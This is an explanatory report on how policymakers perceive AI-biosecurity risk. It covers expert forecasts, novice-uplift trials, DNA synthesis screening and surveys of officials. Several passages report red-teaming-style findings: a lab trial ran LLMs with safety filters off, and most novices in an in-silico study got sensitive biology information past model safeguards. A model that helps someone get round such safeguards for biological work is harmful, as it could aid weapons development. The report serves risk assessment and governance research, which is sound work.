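# How policymakers perceive AI-biosecurity risk, and why most countries have been slow to govern it

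## The risk and the claim that policymakers underrate it

AI-biosecurity risk is the risk that artificial intelligence helps someone cause serious biological harm, on purpose or by accident. Specialists worry most about a pandemic that starts in a laboratory. Long before AI, biologists faced a version of this problem in dual-use research, which is work with good purposes whose results someone could also use to do harm. AI speeds up such work and lets more people do it, because tasks that once took years of training now take less.

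Specialists distinguish biosecurity from biosafety. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) defines biosecurity as stopping people from deliberately making, acquiring or releasing harmful agents, and biosafety as preventing accidents in legitimate research. Most writing about AI and biological risk concerns deliberate harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that accidents deserve more attention. AI lets more people attempt more ambitious experiments, and some of them will be hobbyists or workers in poorly funded laboratories who mean no harm but have no safety staff.

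### Two kinds of system and two fears

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. A famous example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the think tank RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that chatbots produce text, while biological tools produce things like DNA sequences. The website for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* programme lists both among the more important classes of new AI model.

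The two classes need different handling. A chatbot can refuse a request, but a design tool cannot detect what its user intends, as Chan and colleagues point out, so any control has to come from outside the tool. Design tools are also numerous and scattered. Chan and colleagues cite an inventory of 1,107 of them in 76 countries, and developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by a large panel of experts, cites another count, in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. The distinction between the two classes is also weakening, because AI agents, meaning models that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks, can now operate specialist tools for people who could not operate them alone.

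Tina Wünn described the two standard fears in *Exploring AI-Biosecurity Governance in the Global South*, published in December 2024 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats. The first is that AI lowers the barriers to making a biological weapon, so more people could make one. The second is that AI increases the harm by helping someone design a biological agent more dangerous than those in nature. Roughly speaking, frontier models raise the first fear and design tools raise the second, though an AI agent that runs a design tool raises both.

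Experts dispute how much of this has come true, and much of the dispute is about hands-on laboratory skill. In this field, "uplift" means how much better people do a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift exists but shows up mainly in digital work, and that a lack of practical laboratory skill still holds people back. Several AI companies nevertheless released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

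### Where governments can act

A harmful project has to pass through several stages, and a government can intervene at most of them. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), covers these stages for the United States, from AI models and biological data to laboratories, detection and response.

The earliest point at which a government can act is the model itself. It can test models for dangerous abilities, or require developers to do so, and set rules on who gets access to the most capable ones. At present, the large developers mostly run such tests under their own policies. Access rules no longer work for a model once its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can keep a copy and the developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it.

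A digital design can cause harm only after someone turns it into a physical molecule, and most laboratories do that by ordering DNA from a company. DNA synthesis screening means that the seller checks what a customer orders and who the customer is. In the United States, this was voluntary until very recently. On 5 November 2026, the government issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, with a phase-in over 340 days, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of coverage by the journal *Science*. The policy does not cover researchers without federal money, buyers abroad, or machines already in use. Only Congress can extend it to everyone else in the country, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, which adds that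 the legislative text already exists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts under way in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand.

Laboratory oversight includes licences, inspections, safety officers, and review of dual-use research before it begins. It is the main defence against accidents, and GovAI argues that it also reduces some kinds of misuse because a well-run laboratory is harder to steal from.

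The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological weapons and binds 189 countries, but it has no verification system. Prior (2026) complains in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that no independent body exists to inspect any of them. Diplomats are at least aware of AI. A commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that the conference for the treaty's fiftieth anniversary drew attention to the risk from combining biotechnology with AI.

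The last point is outbreak response, which includes disease surveillance, vaccines and spare hospital capacity. These measures work whether a pathogen came from a bat, a leak or a terrorist, so they are easier to justify to a sceptic. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that screening is necessary but only one tool among many, and that more money should go to vaccines and hospital preparedness. Britain is trying to use AI for outbreak response through its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will begin with early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. The lab has £100 million of public money, plus up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, much of it in model credits, according to the government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

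Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND's researchers think no single safeguard is enough and recommend several layers. A country may therefore act early on vaccines, late on DNA orders and not at all on AI models, so there is no single date on which it "regulates" AI-biosecurity risk.

### The claim and its two citations

Many specialists think most countries are late in governing nearly all aspects of AI-biosecurity risk. In *Navigating AI Bio-risk Frontier*, Sarawagi and Namdeo (2026) write that most countries give the intersection of AI and biology little priority because policymakers see it "more as a futuristic issue" and spend their limited resources on more urgent, near-term challenges. They call this a perception gap and warn that it "risks allowing governance to lag behind deployment", when the two ought to develop together. Both are researchers at the Indian Institute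 of Science in Bengaluru, and they wrote in a personal capacity as invited contributors to an Indian journal on chemical and biological weapons.

The article makes that claim in two sentences of its introduction. The rest covers four areas of risk, from design tools to cyberattacks on laboratories, and what existing Indian law could do in each. The article includes no survey or interviews, and it doesn't name any policymaker, in India or elsewhere, who thinks the risk is futuristic.

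It has two citations at this point, both attached to the sentence about governance lagging. A reader could easily take them as support for the whole passage, but the sentence about what policymakers think has no source.

Wünn's piece for NTI, the earlier of the two, relies on a review of national AI strategies across 141 countries of the Global South, none of which mentioned biosecurity in a strategy. This is decent evidence that governance is missing, but it does little to explain why, because the research involved no interviews or surveys of officials. A strategy may omit biosecurity because the ministry had never heard of the risk, because it thought other subjects mattered more, or because the government deals with biological threats in its health or defence laws, which a review of AI strategies would not cover. Most of the 141 countries had no AI strategy at all, so the lack of any mention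 of biosecurity there does not show that they passed over that subject in particular.

The other citation, *Generative AI for Biosciences* (Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), looks more promising because it draws on interviews. The 130 interviewees, who each spoke for 30 to 60 minutes, included 43 people from industry, 41 from universities, 29 from government and 17 classed as "policy". About 76% said that AI misuse in biology was an urgent concern, and 74% wanted clearer governance standards. Concern was highest in the policy group, at 94%.

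The policy group was the most worried, but this is weak evidence against the claim because its members advise on rules and do not make them. They were leaders from bodies such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The government group came from agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and the FBI, and the text gives no separate figure for its level of concern. If the figure for academics was 83%, as Zhang and colleagues report, then the figure for industry and government together must be roughly two thirds. That is lower than for academics, but it does not suggest that officials dismiss the risk. The researchers also sought out these people as experts on the subject, and every institution named is American, so the results don't show how a finance minister in Zambia or a legislator in Peru sees the risk.

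Zhang and colleagues reviewed American and British rules, which are among the most developed anywhere, and found that they concentrate on the moment when someone orders physical DNA and leave AI-driven design largely untouched. This supports Sarawagi and Namdeo's claim that governance lags, which is the claim they cite it for. Their statement about perception may still be true, since researchers who deal with officials often know things that nobody has surveyed. For now it is an informed impression, and a broad one, because it covers "most countries".

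### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the case that policymakers underrate the risk, and that this is why rules come late, needs five premises.

1. Experts judge the risk serious and near.
2. Policymakers judge it distant.
3. Scarce money and staff push it down the agenda.
4. These things cause the governance lag, which is the time between a capability becoming available in a country and a rule or oversight body there covering it.
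5. Better communication by experts would shorten the lag.

Sarawagi and Namdeo assume the experts are right. They assert that policymakers see the risk as distant, that resources are short, and that governance "risks" falling behind as a result. They come close to saying that communication would fix this when they ask for biosecurity specialists on the expert committee that would support India's new AI bodies, so that someone there raises the subject.

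The word "near" matters here because a perception gap exists only where policymakers place the risk further off than experts do. If experts also place it some years away, there may be no gap to close. *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, an undated one-page briefing written for members of the US Congress by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, describes the present risks as low, warns that both fields are changing fast, and gives as its example a malicious actor who uses "future advanced AI". A legislator who reads it and treats the risk as a future one has understood it correctly.

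The same briefing recommends that Congress legislate now, which is consistent with expecting the danger later, because regulation takes time. If a country needs five years to pass a law and to hire and train inspectors, it must decide this year to be ready for a danger five years away. A policymaker can therefore be right about when the danger will arrive but wrong to conclude that the decision can wait. Experts who want to change that policymaker's mind would do better to explain how long regulation takes than to insist that the danger has already arrived.

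The American experience also weakens the inference that countries have been slow to govern the risk because their policymakers underrate it. Zhang and colleagues note that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recognised new biosecurity risks from AI and recommended more investment. Hopkins describes support for DNA screening from both parties and from the industry that would have to do it. Yet screening remained voluntary until November 2026, and the rule still does not cover private buyers. The obstacles Hopkins lists include gridlock in Congress and limits of jurisdiction, and Congress could remain gridlocked even if it were better informed. This experience shows that a government can know about the risk and still act late, although one unusual country cannot show that perception is unimportant elsewhere.

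### Perception, priority and capacity

Sarawagi and Namdeo call the whole problem a "perception gap", but their sentence combines a belief (the issue is futuristic), a ranking (other challenges are more urgent) and a shortage (limited resources). In practice, these three do not always occur together.

A perception gap exists when policymakers judge the risk to be less serious or more distant than experts do. For example, a health minister may never have heard that AI might help someone cause an outbreak, or may have heard it once and dismissed it as something from films. Information is the right remedy, and it is easy to provide. A good briefing from someone the minister trusts might be enough.

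A minister in a country with endemic malaria might believe everything in a briefing on AI-biosecurity risk and still fund malaria control first. A second briefing would not help, because she already accepts the risk but gives malaria higher priority. She might also be right, given how many people malaria kills every year. Lowering the cost to her country could change her decision, either through outside money or through a measure that serves both purposes, such as a disease surveillance system that tracks malaria every week and would also detect an unfamiliar outbreak.

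A third minister accepts the risk, makes it the top priority and gets a law through parliament, then finds that the ministry has no inspectors. This government has a capacity gap. It needs staff, legal powers and laboratories, or an arrangement to borrow them from a neighbour, and neither persuasion nor a new ranking of priorities will supply them. Rich countries have this problem too. 王 reports that the US government assigned its new screening policy to its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, without enough money to carry it out, and Drew Endy of Stanford University pointed out that the agency has a lot to do in a short time. Hopkins suggests that suppliers everywhere may adopt screening to keep selling to American customers, which would give a country with no inspectors part of the benefit at no cost.

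The three ministers look identical from outside because none of their countries has a working rule, so a researcher cannot tell what policymakers think by counting strategies. To tell the cases apart, the researcher has to ask officials directly or watch what they do when they receive information or money.

The gaps can also cause one another. If a ministry employs no biologist, it has nobody to warn the minister about the risk, so a lack of staff leads to a lack of concern. A visiting expert could quickly correct the minister's view, but a biologist on the permanent staff could also brief the minister's successor after the next election.

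## What experts believe about the risk and where they disagree

To judge whether policymakers underrate AI-biosecurity risk, we need a better estimate to compare theirs with, and the natural source is experts on the subject. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed these experts several times since 2024. Most experts think the risk is real and likely to grow, but they disagree greatly about how large it is today.

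### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments), about large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The main question was how likely humans are to cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The researchers repeated the question for thirteen scenarios in which LLMs had gained some new ability, and for others in which companies and governments had introduced safeguards.

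The median expert put the baseline risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year, or about once in 330 years, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study. The estimate rose to 1.5% a year, or about once in 67 years, if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Superforecasters gave similar estimates. The test, from the American non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about how to rescue experiments that have gone wrong, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

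The experts badly misjudged the timing. Most expected the abilities in the scenarios to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and most thought no model would match the virologists until after 2030. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME article that Wish Pittsburgh reposted. By April 2025, the institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the virologists. A second ability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, had probably arrived as well. An official who in January 2025 called this a problem for the next decade would have made the same mistake as most of the experts.

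The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. They thought a fairly short list of measures, most of which governments could require, would remove most of the added risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept the weights of frontier models private and protected the models against users who try to trick them, and if the law required DNA sellers to screen orders and customers.

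AI has now met the condition attached to the experts' 1.5% estimate, but a later survey suggests that experts still put the risk lower. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for a project that began in August 2025, months after o3 had matched the virologists. The median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though a slightly wider definition also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The earlier panel gave the 1.5% in answer to a hypothetical question, and most of its members thought AI was years from meeting the condition. The two panels had different members, so the results don't show that anyone changed their mind.

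Experts also disagreed widely around the median. A quarter of the second panel put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, so even the middle half of the answers spanned a 200-fold range.

An earlier tournament found a gap nearly as wide between specialists and generalists. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median specialist in biological risk put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.01%. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the figures were 3% and 0.8%. But the specialists predicted fewer biological attacks with at least 100,000 deaths than the superforecasters did. Neither group is obviously more reliable, because people who already worry about biological risk are more likely to specialize in it, and generalists may not know the biology.

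### What virologists and a Delphi panel thought

*Virologist Opinions* (Walsh and Gronvall, 2025) is a qualitative study of what people who work with viruses think about AI. The researchers interviewed 21 people for about 45 minutes each between May and July 2024, and analysed 20 of the interviews, 19 of them with academic virologists. All worked at American institutions. The researchers had approached 84 people, mostly people who had published on virology policy, and 54 never replied.

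The virologists generally thought that both the benefits and the risks of AI in their field were still to come. Many had seen AI tools give wrong or incomplete answers, and they were especially doubtful that a chatbot could help a novice write a detailed experimental plan. They also questioned whether AI could design a worse pathogen than nature, since scientists cannot routinely do so. Some couldn't see why an attacker would want to use AI, or even biology, when there are simpler ways to cause harm. Most said that only laboratory experiments, not computer results, would convince them that a model could design a new pathogen.

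The interviewees know virology, but few knew much about the policy debate, and most were unfamiliar with the methods for testing models. Many expected their opinions to change. The interviews took place the year before o3 matched other virologists on the virology test, so they are better evidence of what virologists find hard about their work than of what current models can do.

In *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence*, Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026) looked for agreement among 13 experts from several sectors on the deliberate misuse of synthetic biology and the technologies merging with it, including AI. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel is surveyed in repeated rounds so that its members can reconsider their answers. The study consisted of interviews, two rounds of surveys and two workshops. The experts ranked biological threats consistently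 and agreed on four lines of action: raising awareness, improving training and monitoring, making rules that can adapt quickly, and strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

A panel of 13 is too small to represent the field. The researchers also expected conflicting views, so they counted a shared tendency as consensus even when the panel was not unanimous. Their reading of earlier research, which is perhaps more useful here, finds strong consensus that the risks exist but only moderate agreement on how close the world is to catastrophic misuse. They say some researchers think existing models already give enough guidance to build a pathogen step by step, while others see significant risks but no imminent catastrophe.

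### What happened when novices tried

Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI system can make a beginner competent, which researchers can test. The early experiments, which Chan and colleagues review, tested only written answers and plans. OpenAI tested 100 participants and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet alone, too small to rule out chance. RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans that people made with an LLM and those made without one.

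Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the question in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading LLMs of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

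Only four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The LLM group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also reached that goal about six days sooner. When the tasks were divided into 22 steps, the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

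So few participants succeeded that the main result is compatible with quite a large effect. The researchers had planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group to finish. Given the actual numbers, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, and estimated that an LLM makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that LLMs make success less likely, to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the LLMs of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, though they may still have been of some help.

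The forecasters in the second survey had predicted the trial's outcome, and most were too optimistic about the novices. Their median guess was that 12% would finish with the internet alone and 27% with LLMs. Parry and colleagues report that the superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%, and the virologists the least, at 30% and 40%. The virologists expected beginners to manage fairly well without AI, and their forecasts imply that LLMs raise the success rate by only a third, compared with a doubling for the superforecasters. Their high numbers therefore conflict less than they seem to with the doubts that Walsh and Gronvall heard. An increase of a third is close to the trial's pooled estimate, though with 17 virologists the match may be luck.

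Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the results and each other's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of estimates narrowed. The forecasters said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that LLMs made success five times as likely. They didn't expect such a result soon, predicting that 7% of a group using LLMs would finish in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

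Novices do far better on tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology questions and computing tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had also answered four of the sets, and novices with LLMs outscored them on three. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

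This study also has weaknesses. The ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without LLMs, while the 47 with a scientific background typically did one task each. Some participants had experience testing language models, which most beginners lack. The comparison with experts also favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Still, it is hard to attribute a fourfold effect to these weaknesses alone.

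### Why both results can be true

The two studies used much the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the difference in their results cannot come from better AI and comes mainly from the tasks. An LLM can often supply the complete answer to an on-screen question, but laboratory work requires a long series of steps to succeed. Some of those steps depend on manual skill and observation, and help with one step is wasted if the next one fails. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, presumably because they needed to see what a procedure looks like.

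The novices also scored lower with LLMs than the latest models did alone. Hindustan Times reports that on the Virology Capabilities Test, experts averaged 22%, novices with LLMs scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may reject a correct answer.

Joe Torres, who co-authored the laboratory trial, said that LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the LLMs frequently gave incorrect advice, so novices were held back by more than a lack of hands-on skill. This makes the trial less reassuring about the future, because developers can probably correct bad advice sooner than they can teach someone to handle cells.

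People with basic university training in biology may be more important to watch than beginners. Chan and colleagues suggest that they could gain more from AI because they can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers. Established experts would mainly gain speed and breadth. State programmes would gain least in relative terms, although a small improvement could matter more there. Chan and colleagues therefore warn against directly comparing uplift figures from different kinds of study, and want future tests to measure planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately for each kind of user.

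### What developers report about newer models

The models in both studies are now more than a year old. Much of the evidence on newer models comes from the companies that sell them, which publish safety reports known as system cards.

Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make or use known chemical or biological weapons. Its higher threshold, CB-2, is for a model that could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to create a new chemical or biological weapon. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed this threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model probably falls short. But it criticizes Anthropic for relying largely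 on the opinions of a small number of experts, perhaps fewer than ten, and for not disclosing any independent check of the finding.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. The version for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, has additional safeguards that prevent it from doing certain biology tasks. Anthropic judged that a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop biological weapons, but it was uncertain how much the model might speed up the work of people who already had expertise.

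OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the system card for a model with extra training in biology, reports a middling result of the same kind. The model met OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology and chemistry but not the one for "Critical". Both companies have commercial reasons to find that a model is safe enough to sell, and perhaps also to advertise how powerful it is, so the lack of outside checks is a problem. Some outside review has begun. SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and called this the first review of its kind, according to another edition of Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

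Anthropic's precautions are consistent with the laboratory trial, which did not find significant uplift. Developers add safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model would help, which is a much lower standard than showing that it does. The models with these safeguards are also newer than those in the trial, and a person with a basic technical background may know more than the trial's participants did.

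Companies can also see how people use their models. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which it had blocked users whose work could have supported biological weapons. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the users were working scientists, and that Anthropic could not be certain whether they intended harm. Over 30 days, the company found about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning activity. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that Anthropic estimated its model had given only limited uplift in one of the five cases. None of the five cases involved the lone amateur people usually worry about, although a company that looks for sophisticated research will mostly find trained scientists.

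### Alarmed and sceptical readings of the same evidence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that many malicious people are harmless only because they lack skill, and that if AI gives them the skill, sooner or later one of them will use it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* compares this with the view of David Manheim, who runs a research association concerned with long-term risks and thinks people should first ask why terrorism is so rare. His answer is that most people don't want to commit it. Amodei worries that there may still be many who do. The article adds that motivated people rarely have deep biological expertise, and that AI could supply some of what they lack. Nobody has good data on how many people it would help in this way.

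Some of the experts who are alarmed expect trouble very soon. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that he expects AI's biological abilities to shock the public, as its hacking abilities did this year. He said the next year could bring a major disruption of a commercial system or a "real societal-scale bioweapon incident". He gave no probability, so his warning does not strictly contradict the forecasters' figure of 0.3%, but it leaves a very different impression of the risk.

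On the sceptical side, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the available studies and found them new, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. It concluded that the models and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk, and called for better experiments. Hong and colleagues have since run one, and its result fits the sceptics' view of mid-2025 models. But the sceptics' argument was always partly about the quality of the evidence, and this trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds, so it does not settle the matter in their favour.

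Much depends on how long laboratory skill will remain necessary. Chan and colleagues cite one analysis arguing that people overstate this barrier and that tests of novices therefore understate the risk. NTI's *Risky Business* points to automated laboratories, which reduce the need for years of hands-on training and may allow research without human involvement within a decade. If NTI is right, an experiment on how well students handle cells measures an obstacle that automation will remove. However, the owner of an automated laboratory can check what customers ask it to do. Chan and colleagues also note that no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in an experiment.

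The people who produce this evidence form a small group, so several reports from them do not amount to several independent opinions. Luca Righetti is an author of both the first forecasting study and the laboratory trial. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio is an author of the same forecasting study and of the study of computer-based tasks, which used SecureBio's virology test. An industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped fund the laboratory trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though it had no authority over the design. These ties do not make the results wrong, and the researchers who ran the trial registered their main outcome in advance and published a result that most forecasters had not expected.

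### What "underrating" can mean

Experts broadly agree that AI already helps people with the knowledge side of biology, that laboratory work remains harder, and that the risk will probably grow as models improve. The forecasters also agreed that safeguards would reduce the risk considerably. Experts disagree about how large the risk is now, how much of a barrier practical skill is, and whether malicious people would choose this route at all.

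Experts don't share a single estimate against which policymakers' views can be judged. A minister who puts the chance of a large human-caused epidemic next year at 0.1% or at 1% is well within the range of expert opinion. A minister who has never heard of the risk, or who thinks it impossible, is outside that range.

Even a minister who accepts the median figure might not put the risk first. A 0.3% annual chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people works out at a minimum of 300 expected deaths a year worldwide. The expected toll could be higher because such an epidemic could kill millions, but 300 will look small to a minister who also has to fund malaria control. The case for acting depends heavily on the worst outcomes, on which specialists and superforecasters have differed by a factor of 100.

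The charge that policymakers underrate the risk is stronger when it concerns how the risk changes over time. A policymaker who sees that today's chatbots make poor laboratory assistants, and concludes that the subject can wait until the 2030s, is relying on the kind of timetable that experts themselves got wrong in 2025. The charge is also stronger against a policymaker who assumes that nothing useful can be done, because the median expert thought that safeguards on models and mandatory DNA screening would cut the risk in a dangerous scenario by about two thirds. To find out whether policymakers underrate the risk, researchers would have to ask them how serious they think it is, when they expect it to arrive, and what they think would reduce it.

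## How policymakers rank the risk in surveys

Three large surveys have measured what officials, or mixed groups that include officials, fear from AI or from the world in general. None included a question about AI-biosecurity risk itself. Respondents rated AI and biological threats in separate questions, so any conclusion about how they see the combined risk is an inference. The separate ratings are still informative because, between 2024 and 2026, concern about AI rose while concern about biological threats fell.

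### Who answered

Only one of the surveys was limited to officials. In *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,028 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships. They surveyed 524 in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, about six months before and after the release of ChatGPT. CivicPulse, a non-profit that keeps a list of American officials, drew the samples at random from places with more than 1,000 residents.

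This is the most careful of the surveys because it used random sampling, but it covers the officials with the least power over the risk. Town councillors do not regulate AI models or oversee high-security laboratories. Local officials do have some influence on higher levels of government, and Hatz and colleagues note that Seattle's AI guidelines helped shape Washington state law. They also warn that their results may not hold for state or federal policymakers, or for other countries.

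The United Nations (2024) surveyed more than 1,100 people in 136 countries for its first Global Risk Report, published in July 2025, according to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development. For the second edition, the UN surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries between February and April 2026 and published the results on 15 September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). In both surveys, respondents came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and the overall rankings pool their answers.

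The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) also relies on a mixed group. It uses responses from 1,302 people, whom the Forum surveyed in August and September 2025, mostly through its own network. Only 124 of them, about 10%, worked in government, compared with 495 in business. Every answer counts equally, so the overall results can hide the officials' views. Europe and North America supplied 56% of the sample and sub-Saharan Africa less than 6%. If the officials had the same geographical spread as the whole sample, about seven of them came from sub-Saharan Africa, which is very little evidence for a claim about most countries.

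None of the three surveys gives separate results for national legislators, parliamentary staff or diplomats, who would have to pass a law on AI models or negotiate about AI at the Biological Weapons Convention. Hatz and colleagues knew of only one earlier survey of American officials' opinions on AI, in which Horowitz and Kahn asked 690 officials, also local, about technologies such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery.

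### What officials expect from AI

American local officials mostly expect AI to worsen problems that people can already see. Across both years, 83% thought it would increase surveillance, 69% misinformation and 59% political polarization, while 64% thought it would weaken data security. Almost half (48%) expected fewer local jobs. But 62% expected more innovation, and 51% expected better local transport and infrastructure.

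These results include no biological harms because nobody asked the officials about any. The survey had 17 questions about AI's effects, and Hatz and colleagues name 17 effects in their results. The list includes physical health and war between great powers, but nothing about outbreaks, pathogens or biological weapons. The officials also gave their opinions on 15 policies, from data privacy rules to a universal basic income. The policy closest to biosecurity is a general requirement that AI systems be safe, robust and fair, which 72% supported.

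We therefore can't conclude that these officials overlooked biological risk. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of questions reflected their own priorities. One of them was a researcher at GovAI, which now publishes on AI and biosafety, so in 2022 the subject was apparently not obvious even to specialists in AI governance.

The answers about war hint at how officials might have responded. Although 24% said they didn't know, 56% thought AI would make a war between great powers more likely. People who believe that are unlikely to dismiss an AI-assisted epidemic as too far-fetched to consider, though they might still doubt it for other reasons.

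Fifty-four percent of the officials did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. The second finding may partly explain the first, since few people prepare for decisions they don't expect to make.

The share of surveyed officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Support rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%. Yet Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in how much harm or benefit officials expected from AI. The two samples contained different people, and the release of ChatGPT was not the only event that year, so the results don't prove anything about individual officials. But they are evidence against the assumption that officials have to become more worried before they will support rules.

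International respondents also worry more about misinformation than about AI when it is listed as a separate risk. In the United Nations' 2024 survey, misinformation ranked third of 28 risks, while AI and other frontier technologies ranked 17th. According to Hatz and colleagues, the largest survey of AI researchers also found particular concern about misinformation, as well as inequality and authoritarian control.

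### Where biological threats rank

The UN scores the "importance" of each risk by combining how likely people think it is with how severe they think it would be. In 2024, inaction on climate change came first with 37.2, and a "space-based event" came last with 23.4. Misinformation scored 35.4. "Biorisks" came 11th with 32.3, just ahead of a new pandemic with 32.1, and AI scored 31.0.

The ranks make these differences look larger than they are. Biorisks ranked six places above AI but scored only 1.3 points higher, and 2.2 points separated 10th place from 20th. A slightly different group of respondents could easily have produced a different order in the middle of the table.

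Combining likelihood with severity also means that a risk people consider unlikely but devastating can get the same score as one they consider likely but moderate. Most experts consider a very deadly human-caused epidemic unlikely but devastating, so a minister who agreed with them might still give biorisks a middling score.

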